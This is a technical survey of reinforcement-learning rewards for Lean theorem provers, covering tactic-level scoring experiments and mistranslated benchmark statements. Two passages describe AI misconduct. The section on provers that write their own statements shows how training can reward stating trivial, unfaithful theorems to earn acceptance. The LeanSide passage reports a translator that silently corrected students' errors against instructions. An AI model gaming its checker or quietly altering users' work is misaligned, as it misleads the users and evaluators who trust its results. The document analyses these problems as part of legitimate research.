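Jia and colleagues do not analyse proof assistants, so applying their theorem to Lean is an inference from their definitions. The result depends on what a state contains.

Kim and Yun use the whole proof so far as the state, so the last state and the final tactic together make up the complete proof. The ratio for that state and action is therefore the ratio for the whole attempt, which makes the two coverage coefficients equal and removes the saving from 1,024 to 2. Jia and colleagues make the same observation about language models that add each new token to everything they have written.

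If the state is instead Lean's current list of goals, different proofs can reach the same state. For example, a simplification tactic and an explicit rewrite may leave the same goal. A ten-tactic proof with two such alternatives at each step has 1,024 possible texts but only one goal at each stage. C can then be 2 again, and the theorem's bound requires about one five-hundredth of the data. The learner can combine the start of one attempt with the end of another if both passed through the same goal.

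This requires the goal to contain everything that affects what follows, including the other open goals and any remaining time limit. It also requires the prover to choose tactics from the goal alone. AlphaProof and NanoProof come close because they choose tactics from Lean's goals. A prover that writes a whole proof conditions on its own earlier text, so two attempts at the same goal may continue differently depending on how they reached it. If past attempts never reached a goal that the proof needs, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

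Treating goals as states also resolves the problem with products, because the accept signal becomes a sum, with 1 for the tactic that completes the proof and 0 for every other tactic. But then every step reward can be read from the outcome, so none are hidden. Jia and colleagues compare outcomes with step rewards that add up to the outcome. Lean's report that a tactic ran without error is a different kind of label, so their theorem cannot settle whether training on that label helps.

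### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

A model can also learn to judge steps when its training rewards it only for judging results. Uesato and colleagues saw a sign of this when their outcome reward model agreed with human step labels more often than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used this effect to train a model in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in words, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the result is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the labels.

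After training on about 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. A model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, though it started from an older model, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality about information. It gives a minimum for how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the correct step labels:

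```
information about steps ≥ difficulty − error − looseness
```

Difficulty is the uncertainty about the result before the model reasons. Error is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's rate of wrong predictions. Looseness is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the correct step labels were known. The reasoning must contain at least as much information about the steps as the difficulty minus the error and the looseness. If right and wrong results are equally likely, the difficulty is 1 bit. With a 10% error rate, the error is 0.47 bits, and if the step labels fully determine the result, the looseness is 0, so the minimum is 0.53 bits. A yes-or-no result never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so this minimum can't reach the 3.3 bits needed to locate an error among ten equally likely steps. The ProcessBench score shows that the model learned much more than the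 minimum.

The gains were smaller on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns and the steps determine the result less closely. On these tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. A larger model improved on three of the four sets of tasks but got worse on the fourth.

These labels show whether a step is valid, but not whether it makes progress. Fan and colleagues object to estimating step labels by sampling continuations, because a model may reach the right answer from a wrong step. On ProcessBench, two models trained on such estimates scored below 30, although a third reached 61.7. The low scores are partly due to the models being trained to estimate progress, when ProcessBench tests whether they can find mistakes.

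Lean already labels formal proofs as valid or invalid, so training a model to predict those labels is less useful. A more natural use for such a model is judging the chain of thought before the proof, which Lean does not check. But Lean can accept a proof that comes after a bad argument, as in the earlier example with sin 2x. This makes the inequality looser, so it guarantees less about whether a model trained on Lean's verdicts would learn to recognise bad reasoning.

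## Experiments that reward single tactics as well as whole proofs

Theory leaves open whether a prover learns more when each tactic has its own label. Kim and Yun (ICLR 2026) tested this by training two provers with the accept signal alone, with tactic scores alone, and with both. The combination usually did best, but the gains were small, and some of them appeared even when the scores did not show which tactic had failed.

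### From Lean's error log to a score for each tactic

The provers in this experiment write a whole proof without any reasoning in words. Lean checks the proof, and the training program looks for each tactic in Lean's error log. It then assigns these scores:

- 1 to every tactic in an accepted proof;
- −0.05 to each tactic before the first error in a rejected proof;
- −0.1 to the tactic with the first error and to every tactic after it.

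Kim and Yun call the treatment of tactics after the first error "first-error propagation". Even sound tactics get no positive score in a rejected proof. If Lean runs out of time, the verdict and all the tactic scores are 0, so these tactics score slightly higher than sound tactics in a proof with an error.

The program then calculates two advantages, using the average verdict for all the proofs of the same theorem:

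```
outcome advantage = (verdict − group mean) / group standard deviation
tactic advantage  = tactic score − group mean
```

Every token of a proof gets the outcome advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. The first token of each tactic also gets the tactic advantage. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it largely determines what kind of step follows.

### The update for four proofs

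Kim and Yun had the model write four proofs of each theorem. Suppose Lean accepts one of them. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the outcome advantage is +1.73 for the accepted proof and −0.58 for each rejected one. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give +1.5 and −0.5.) The tactic advantages are:

- 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 in the accepted proof;
- −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 before the first error in a rejected proof;
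- −0.1 − 0.25 = −0.35 from the first error onward.

Adding the two advantages gives +2.48 for the first token of each tactic in the accepted proof. In a rejected proof, the first token of a tactic gets −0.88 if the tactic is sound and −0.93 if it is faulty. All other tokens stay at +1.73 in the accepted proof and −0.58 in a rejected one.

The first token of a sound tactic in a rejected proof is therefore penalized more than under ordinary GRPO, which would give it −0.58. The error log accounts for only 0.05 of the difference. The rest comes from the verdict on the whole proof, which now counts more at the start of each tactic.

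The table repeats the calculation for each possible number of accepted proofs. "Faulty" includes any tactic after the first error.

| Accepted proofs | Accepted proof, first tokens | Accepted proof, other tokens | Rejected proof, first token of a sound tactic | Rejected proof, first token of a faulty tactic | Rejected proof, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | – | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
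| 1 of 4 | +2.48 | +1.73 | −0.88 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.50 | +1.00 | −1.55 | −1.60 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.83 | +0.58 | −2.53 | −2.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

The gap between sound and faulty tactics is always 0.05. That is about 5% of a faulty tactic's total when one proof succeeds, but half of it when none do. Error locations therefore matter most, relative to the rest of the update, for theorems that the model fails to prove in all four attempts. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from these groups, and they are common with only four attempts. A model that proves a theorem 25% of the time will fail all four attempts in 32% of groups, and one that proves it 5% of the time will do so in 81%.

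When all four proofs fail, both scores are penalties, but training on them can still improve the model. If the model begins half its proofs with a sound tactic and half with a faulty one, the larger penalty on the faulty tactic makes the sound one more likely, because the two probabilities sum to 1. But if all four proofs begin with the same sound `intro h` and fail later, the update makes `intro h` less likely. Subtracting the average tactic score would avoid this, but the method subtracts the average verdict, which is 0 here.

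### Results on two benchmarks

The main experiment used STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters that Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma had trained to invent conjectures and prove them. Kim and Yun drew 10,000 training samples at random from STP-Lean's dataset of 3.26 million proofs. They also trained a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, but its proofs were too poor for reinforcement learning, so they first gave it supervised training on 500,000 samples from the same dataset. Each run took less than a day on four graphics processors. Scoring the tactics added almost no overhead.

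The tests were MiniF2F and ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks. The table gives pass@64 with the standard deviation that Kim and Yun report.

| Prover and training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean before reinforcement learning | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
| Accept signal only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
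| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before reinforcement learning | 57.2% ± 0.2 | 17.7% ± 0 |
| Accept signal only | 57.4% ± 0.4 | 17.6% ± 0.8 |
| Tactic scores only | 57.8% ± 1 | 17.6% ± 0.3 |
| Both | 57.8% ± 0.4 | 18.5% ± 0.3 |

On MiniF2F, the combination improved STP-Lean's score by 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for the accept signal alone. On ProofNet, neither method improved STP-Lean's pass@64, but with 32 attempts the combination raised its score from 17.2% ± 0 to 18.6% ± 0.3, while the accept signal alone raised it to 17.4% ± 0.6. The gains for the DeepSeek model were mostly smaller.

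Each difference amounts to only a few problems. On MiniF2F, the combination's 1.3-point advantage over the accept signal alone is about three problems. On ProofNet, which has 186 test problems, the DeepSeek model's 0.9-point advantage is fewer than two.

The combination's advantage is more consistent in direction than in size. Across both provers, both benchmarks, and both 32 and 64 attempts, the combination beat the accept signal alone in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons are not independent, though, because the same trained models appear in several of them. Kim and Yun don't say how many repetitions their standard deviations cover. They took all the scores from each model's final checkpoint, so the spread probably reflects repeated testing of one trained model, not repeated training. Retraining with a different random seed could change the result by more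 than the table suggests.

The model trained on both signals became less uncertain about its next token, which could have made its attempts too similar. But its later attempts still varied enough to solve new problems. Its MiniF2F score rose by 2.1 points when it had 64 attempts instead of 32, about the same as the 2.2-point rise after training on the accept signal alone.

Kim and Yun also compare two proofs of a 1960 IMO problem, part of which requires showing that x < 45/8. The original STP-Lean clears a fraction and calls `nlinarith`, which fails. The trained model assumes that x is at least 45/8, proves an intermediate inequality, and derives a contradiction. It also uses `nlinarith`, but on narrower goals that the tactic can prove. This fits the idea that the model learned when to use the tactic, though they acknowledge that the example is an anecdote.

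### How much the error locations matter

Training on "tactic scores only" still uses the verdict on the whole proof, because every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, but the verdict reaches the model only through the first tokens. With this training, STP-Lean barely improved on MiniF2F and got worse on ProofNet. Kim and Yun say that the training settled too early because it lacked a global objective.

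They also changed parts of the combined method to see what mattered. The table gives pass@64 for STP-Lean.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| −0.5 instead of −0.1 from the first error onward | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 18.6% ± 0.8 |
| −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |
| No first-error propagation | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
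| Tactic advantage on all of a tactic's tokens | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
| Tactic advantage on its last token | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |
| Tactic advantage on its first token and some uncertain ones | 57.1% ± 0.5 | 18.5% ± 0.3 |
| No subtraction of the group mean from tactic scores | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
| Accept signal only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |

Giving every tactic in a rejected proof the same penalty removes all information about where the error is. A model trained this way still scored 58.7% on MiniF2F, 0.8 points above training on the accept signal alone. Adding the error locations gained another 0.5 points, which is about one problem and well within the noise. With 32 attempts, the version without error locations scored slightly higher, at 57.7% ± 0.2 against 57.1% ± 0.8. Much of the MiniF2F gain could therefore come from giving more weight to the first token of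 each tactic.

ProofNet provides better evidence that the error locations help. Including them raised the score from 17.6% to 18.6% with 32 attempts and from 18.1% to 19.0% with 64. But the accept signal alone also reached 19.0% with 64 attempts.

Changing the penalty for faulty tactics from −0.1 to −0.5 made the reward gap between sound and faulty tactics nine times as large, but the MiniF2F score stayed at 59.2%. If error locations were important, giving them more weight should have changed the score.

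Moving the tactic advantage to the last token lowered the MiniF2F score to 57.5%, and spreading it over all tokens gave 57.8%. Kim and Yun attribute the better result for the first token to its role in choosing the tactic. This seems plausible for a choice between `linarith` and `positivity`, but less so when the mistake is in what follows the tactic's name. In the failed proof of `swap_and`, the model wrote `exact h.left` where it needed `exact h.right`, so the extra penalty falls on `exact`, even though that was the right tactic.

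Dropping the group-mean baseline from the tactic advantage lowered the score to 57.4%. Without this baseline, every tactic's first token gets an extra +1 even when all four proofs succeed and there is no difference to learn from. Including the rewards of later tactics in each tactic's credit also lowered the score, to 57.5%. Kim and Yun found training with this return-based method unstable.

Several of these changes made the combined method worse than the accept signal alone on MiniF2F. The full method scored highest or tied for highest on both benchmarks, but all these scores come from the test problems. If Kim and Yun chose the full method because of these results, some of its advantage is luck.

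Kim and Yun also tried time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for checking a proof during training. Five seconds gave the worst results because Lean often ran out of time even on fairly simple proofs. Fifteen seconds gave the best balance, and limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30. They suggest that a moderate limit encourages short proofs, which generalise better. They tested the limits only with the combined reward, so it is unclear whether the same limit would help with the accept signal alone.

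### Errors in separate branches

First-error propagation suits a proof in which each tactic depends on the one before, but some proofs have independent parts:

```lean
theorem two_parts (a b : ℝ) (h : a < b) : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 ∧ a < b + 1 := by
  constructor
  · linarith
  · linarith
```

`linarith` handles linear inequalities, so it can't prove that a square is never negative. The first use fails, and Lean rejects the proof. The second use works, because a < b + 1 follows from h and doesn't depend on the first use. But under Kim and Yun's rule, `constructor` scores −0.05 and both uses of `linarith` score −0.1.

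If the theorem stated the two parts in the opposite order, the successful `linarith` would come first and score −0.05. The score of the same sound tactic thus depends on whether an unrelated error comes before or after it. In a group with one accepted proof, an earlier error lowers the tactic's first-token advantage from −0.88 to −0.93. When all four proofs fail, an earlier error doubles the tactic's penalty from −0.05 to −0.10.

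Kim and Yun justify penalizing tactics after the first error on the grounds that they build on an invalid beginning. A later tactic cannot make the proof valid as written, but it can still correctly prove its own part. Their value model doesn't support the penalty either. In that model, the chance of success drops to 0 at the first error and stays there, so later tactics should receive a reward of 0, not another penalty.

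The rule still seems to help on average. Without it, STP-Lean's pass@64 fell from 59.2% to 58.2% on MiniF2F and from 19.0% to 18.3% on ProofNet. One possible reason is that Lean usually stops running a sequence of tactics at the first error. Without first-error propagation, a program that looks only for errors would count the later tactics in that sequence as sound, even though Lean never ran them.

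A more precise rule would penalise only the tactics that Lean skipped or that depended on the failed part. The separate `linarith` would then keep its −0.05. Lean can report the goals before and after each tactic it runs, which would help a program follow the branches. Kim and Yun compared their rule with no propagation, but not with a rule that follows branches.

### Scoring the style of accepted proofs

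Detailed rewards did less well in experiments with Leanabell-Prover-V2, which revises its proofs using Lean's error messages. Ji and colleagues started from the Kimina model and trained it on about 3,800 theorems. In an appendix, they test three additions to the basic reward for success or failure, with scores reported on MiniF2F at 32 attempts per problem.

| Reward | MiniF2F |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
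| With a reward based on the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| With a reward for powerful automated tactics | 68.0% |
| With a reward for reducing the number of goals | 67.2% |

The three additions to the basic reward changed the number of problems solved by about +2, −1 and −3. Ji and colleagues do not report the spread of these scores, so none of the additions shows a clear effect.

The reward for reducing the number of goals shows how hard it is to measure progress with a simple count. A tactic scores 1 − (goals after / goals before), or 0 if the result is negative. In the four-tactic proof of `swap_and`, `intro h` leaves one goal and scores 0. `constructor` makes the necessary split of one goal into two, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, so it also scores 0. The last two tactics score 0.5 and 1 because they reduce the count from two to one and then to none. The proof with `tauto` earns the maximum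 score with its only tactic.

The reward based on the number of tactics is harder to interpret, because Ji and colleagues say that fewer tactics often mean a better proof, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward. Taken literally, the formula favours longer proofs and can penalise accepted ones. Suppose Lean accepts two of four proofs, one with 20 tactics and one with five. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the rewards are 21, 6, 0 and 0, with an average of 6.75. The five-tactic proof is below average, so it gets a negative advantage even though Lean accepted it. The formula may be missing a minus sign or some scaling.

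These experiments provide little evidence about rewarding sound tactics in failed proofs. Ji and colleagues added the detailed rewards only to accepted proofs, so the rewards could influence which accepted proofs the model preferred but could not identify errors in rejected ones. They also combined the rewards into a single total for each attempt. The training algorithm, DAPO, skips theorems for which all attempts succeed or all fail, so detailed rewards could not help in the case where Kim and Yun's method gives error locations the most relative weight.

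Such groups were also less common. Ji and colleagues chose theorems that the model had proved in one-eighth to one-half of its initial attempts, then sampled 24 attempts at each during training. Even for a theorem with a one-in-eight chance of success, all 24 attempts would fail only about 4% of the time. With four attempts, as in Kim and Yun's experiment, all four would fail about 59% of the time.

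### Training without a verdict on the whole proof

In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a prover, LeanListener, without using the verdict on its whole proofs. LeanListener starts from ReProver, an earlier model that proposes one tactic at a time using relevant theorems from a library. The training goals come from proofs written by people. For each goal, the model proposes eight tactics and Lean runs them. GRPO then compares tactics for the same goal instead of whole proofs of the same theorem.

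A tactic that Lean rejects earns 0. Otherwise, its reward depends on x, the number of goals before the tactic minus the number after:

```
reward = 2 · ln(1 + e^(x/2))
```

Closing one goal gives x = 1 and a reward of about 1.95. A tactic like `intro h`, which leaves the number of goals unchanged, gets a reward of 1.39. `constructor` adds a goal, so x is −1 and the reward is about 0.95, which is more than an error gets. The count-based reward for Leanabell-Prover-V2 gave `constructor` nothing.

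The formula still gives a bad choice the same reward as a good one when both leave the same number of goals. In the proof that every natural number has a larger one, offering n + 1 and offering 0 each leave one goal, so both earn 1.39, although the goal left by 0 can't be proved.

After training, the model was much better at writing tactics that run, but it proved barely more theorems. The share of its top eight proposals that were valid rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, and the share of goals for which all its proposals failed fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. The share of theorems it proved with a single search rose from 52.76% to 53.21%. On a harder test with theorems that require unfamiliar library results, that share rose from 40.86% to 41.11%. Rajaee and colleagues report no spread for these results.

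Both models proved a similar number of theorems within ten minutes, but LeanListener reached the same totals in up to 20% less time. Its proofs were also generally shorter. A search that tries fewer invalid tactics can follow more useful ones in the same time, even if it eventually proves almost the same set of theorems.

Rewarding validity alone gave worse results. Rajaee and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the model on pairs of tactics, so that it would prefer valid tactics to invalid ones. When they regularly updated the model that generated the pairs, one version raised the share of valid proposals to 44.8%, but all versions proved fewer theorems (50.3% to 50.9%) than the original ReProver. With a fixed set of pairs, the share of theorems proved fell to between 31.3% and 36.0%, and the average proposal grew from 22 tokens to more than 110. Rajaee and colleagues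 suspect that the model learned to write longer tactics because length happened to be associated with validity in the pairs.

The paper credits GRPO's better results partly to its more detailed reward, which counts goals. But the comparison changes both the reward and the training algorithm. Training GRPO with a reward for validity alone would have shown how much the goal counts contributed.

### Comparing the experiments

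| | STP-Lean with tactic scores | Leanabell-Prover-V2 | LeanListener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10,000 samples from a dataset of generated proofs | About 3,800 translated problems | Goals from proofs written by people |
| What the detailed reward measures | Whether a tactic comes before the first error | Number of tactics, automation or goals closed | Whether a tactic runs and how many goals it closes |
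| Role of the verdict | Reward for the whole proof and part of each tactic score | Main reward | Not used |
| Change from the comparison model | +1.3 points on MiniF2F with 64 attempts | −1.2 to +0.8 points on MiniF2F with 32 attempts | +0.45 points on LeanDojo with one search |
| Spread | ±0.5 for both scores | Not reported | Not reported |

The baseline for LeanListener is ReProver before the extra training, while the other two baselines are models trained by reinforcement learning on success or failure alone. Because the baselines differ, as do the models and benchmarks, the last row of changes cannot be used to rank the rewards.

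Kim and Yun provide the best evidence that tactic labels can help, because only they used the labels to tell the model where its failed proofs went wrong. But the version with equal penalties suggests that error locations account for less of the MiniF2F gain than the main result implies. In LeanListener, rewarding tactics that run and close goals made search faster, which is evidence of a narrower benefit.

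Repeated training runs would help to distinguish a small benefit from chance, and tests on stronger provers would show whether the benefit holds for them too. The models in these experiments are much weaker than later ones, most of which also reason at length in words before writing a proof. Tactic labels cover only the proof, and Kim and Yun leave open how to reward the individual steps of the reasoning that precedes it.

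Two related papers study other ways of judging steps. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues warn that, in language-model reasoning generally, learned process reward models often give noisy scores. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) work on process reward models for Lean. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with such a model because they knew of no large set of step labels for training one in Lean. A learned model could try to judge whether a valid tactic makes progress, which Lean's error log can't show, but its judgements could be wrong.

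## Proofs of the wrong statement

Neither the accept signal nor the tactic scores test whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If it doesn't, a prover can earn the full reward for a valid proof without solving the intended problem.

The kernel cannot detect this, because it only checks the proof against the formal statement. Suppose the original problem behind `swap_and` was to show that "p or q" implies "q or p", and a translator wrote `∧` instead of `∨`. The kernel would still accept the same proof term. It never receives the English sentence, and no rule of the logic connects English words to Lean types. Lean rejects badly formed statements, such as one that adds a number to a proposition, but a well-formed statement can still have the wrong meaning.

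A faithful formalization is a formal statement that means the same as the informal one it stands for. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces a problem from its original wording to a prover's published score and finds that Lean gives certainty only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to check by other means that the original problem is correct, that the translation keeps its meaning, and that the scoring program works.

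### Five ways to misstate a theorem

Lean's arithmetic differs from textbook arithmetic in places, because its functions must return a value for every input of the right type. Natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero:

```lean
theorem sub_then_add (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  sorry
```

The theorem (a − b) + b = a is false for natural numbers in Lean, even though it looks obvious, because Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 2. By the same rule, 2 − 3 = 0 can be proved in Lean. Using the integers, ℤ, would make the theorem true.

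Lean also defines division by zero as zero:

```lean
theorem one_div_never_zero (x : ℝ) : 1 / x ≠ 0 := by
  sorry
```

A textbook can state that 1/x is never zero, because readers exclude x = 0, where 1/x is undefined. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so x = 0 is a counterexample and the theorem needs the hypothesis x ≠ 0.

A missing condition can also have nothing to do with Lean's arithmetic. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a standard theorem of analysis, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.) One translation is:

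```lean
theorem has_max {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) : ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

This version is false because the empty set is compact and no function has a maximum on it. It needs the condition that K is nonempty. The English sentence omits that condition too, so translating it literally produces the wrong statement.

Leaving out a condition does not always make a theorem false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version drops the requirement that a vector space be finite-dimensional, a requirement they describe as essential. But the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, implies that every subspace has a complement, so the result holds in any dimension. The Lean version is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

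Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem empty. Take the problem "Let x be less than 1 or greater than 2. Show that x² − 3x + 2 is positive." A careless translator might list the two conditions as separate hypotheses, which turns "or" into "and":

```lean
theorem outside_roots (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 1) (h₂ : 2 < x) :
    0 < x ^ 2 - 3 * x + 2 := by
  exfalso
  linarith
```

`exfalso` lets the prover derive a contradiction instead of the stated conclusion, and `linarith` finds one, since no number is both below 1 and above 2. The same two tactics would prove any other conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found contradictory hypotheses in a problem from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The hypotheses required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence, but zero always counts as a period.

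A formal statement can also claim less than intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* shows how this happens when a translator swaps "there is" and "for every":

```lean
theorem has_max_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) : ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro y hy
  exact ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The original theorem needs a single x at which f is at least as large as at every other point. This version allows a different x for each y, so choosing x = y proves it without using compactness or continuity. Other weak translations omit part of a question, such as when equality holds in an inequality, or supply an answer that contestants had to find.

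### How common the errors are

Two teams checked widely used benchmarks by hand. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checked every problem in MiniF2F against its source. Ospanov and colleagues also had Lean experts grade two autoformalization systems, Herald and Kimina, which translate ordinary-language mathematics into Lean. Each system had up to 128 attempts per problem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on university-level statements. The system best at producing valid Lean was an agent that could use tools, including Lean's feedback.

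| Statements | Number | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 371 | Poiroux and colleagues | 118 contain mistakes (31.8%) |
| MiniF2F | 488 | Ospanov and colleagues | Over 300 needed correction; 16 were unprovable |
| Herald's translations of MiniF2F test problems | 244 | Lean experts | 62.7% faithful |
| Kimina's translations of the same problems | 244 | Lean experts | 90.6% faithful |
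| The agent's translations in *Beyond Compilation* | 227 | A model, with human review of its rejections | 87.2% compile; at least 23.8% compile but are wrong |

About 54 of the agent's 198 translations that compiled were wrong (27%). In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of translations changed the meaning.

The MiniF2F corrections fix many simplified statements as well as mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues class 88 problems as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, meaning that the formal goal was significantly easier than the original.

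Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs to search for defects in 13 versions of five benchmarks, including MiniF2F and ProofNet. The search produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings, such as a division whose denominator the program could not show to be nonzero. Lean confirmed defects in 398 of them. Half of those concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, rather than mistranslations, and some problems appear in several versions, so the total does not give an error rate. The audit did not cover PutnamBench, which prover developers also use widely.

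Faulty statements distort scores in both directions. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the difficulty of 45 oversimplified test problems, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 27 of them instead of 37. It also solved 5 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable. Over the whole test set, its score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. That drop is about four times the 1.3-point gain that Kim and Yun found from adding tactic scores. However, a comparison between two models on the same version of a benchmark is less sensitive to such faults than either model's score.

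### Wrong statements as training problems

Provers need far more formal problems than people have written. AlphaProof trained on 80 million machine-translated statements, according to a Nature press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 1.64 million for Goedel-Prover. Reading AlphaProof's collection at one minute per statement would take one person more than 650 years of full-time work. The press release gives no estimate of how many statements were translated faithfully.

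A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training a prover. If a problem about positive integers becomes a true theorem about all natural numbers, the prover still has to find a valid proof, and what it learns applies to other theorems. For training, the statement only has to be a meaningful problem of suitable difficulty.

Some of the worst translations have little effect on training with GRPO. Every attempt to prove a false statement fails, and every attempt to prove a trivially weak one succeeds, so both use computing time without teaching the model anything. Selecting problems by success rate removes many of these statements.

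Contradictory hypotheses are harder to filter out. If the contradiction takes some effort to find, the model will succeed in some attempts and fail in others, so the statement looks like a useful problem. Training then rewards the model for looking for contradictions in the hypotheses. That skill is useful in a proof by contradiction, but the model cannot solve a faithful problem with consistent hypotheses by that skill alone.

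When someone claims that an AI has solved a particular problem, the formal statement has to match the description in words, because readers rely on that description. A model produced AlphaProof's practice problems, but people translated its IMO problems into formal statements.

Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina's translator with the prover Goedel-V2 and tested them on MiniF2F problems stated in words. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when the team gave no credit for proofs of excessively simplified versions of the original competition problems. With the corrected benchmark, the scores were 74.2% and 69.7%.

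### When the prover also writes the statement

Let f be 1 if the formal statement is faithful and 0 if it is not. People want a prover to maximise f × accept, but Lean can supply only the accept signal. If the training program fixes the statement, the model cannot change f. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, f can vary between attempts, and a reward for acceptance alone ignores that variation.

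Suppose a model makes eight attempts to state and prove the theorem about maxima. Four attempts state it faithfully, and one of those proofs succeeds. The other four swap the quantifiers as in `has_max_swapped`, and all four succeed. Five of the eight attempts earn the reward, so the group average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The average advantages are then:

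- (0.77 − 3 × 1.29) / 4 ≈ −0.77 for the faithful attempts;
- +0.77 for the attempts with swapped quantifiers.

The update makes the model less likely to write the faithful statement, even though it can sometimes prove that statement. Over many problems, such updates could teach the model to state something trivial every time. Comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the theorem would prevent this, but someone has to write that copy first.

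Revising a translation until Lean compiles it creates similar pressure, even without further training. In *Beyond Compilation*, Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's improvement in writing valid Lean, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the test for meaning.

*LeanSide* (2026) translates students' written proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps. Some students' mistakes prevented the Lean version from compiling, so the program corrected them without telling the student, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. The student may then wrongly conclude that the original step was right.

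Adding a reward for faithfulness would counter this pressure, but the training program would need to estimate f. If it uses a language model as the judge, the prover can learn to write statements that the judge wrongly rates as faithful.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Lean users discussed the result in a Zulip thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

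Thomas Bloom, who had posted the problem on the website, replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which came from two problem collections published in 1997. The harder version came from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and the new proof appeared to leave it open. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder question in mind and miswritten it.

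Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that Erdős left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Nobody noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization, but the translation into Lean was probably not at fault. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that the formal statement faithfully captured a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. By his and Bloom's accounts, the change happened in Erdős's writing, before anyone used Lean. To find it, a reviewer would have had to compare the website with the 1996 paper, not with the Lean code.

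Other Erdős problems did have errors in their Lean versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI systems found a missing hypothesis in the formal statement of problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in that of problem 480, which required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

### Lean proofs of new results

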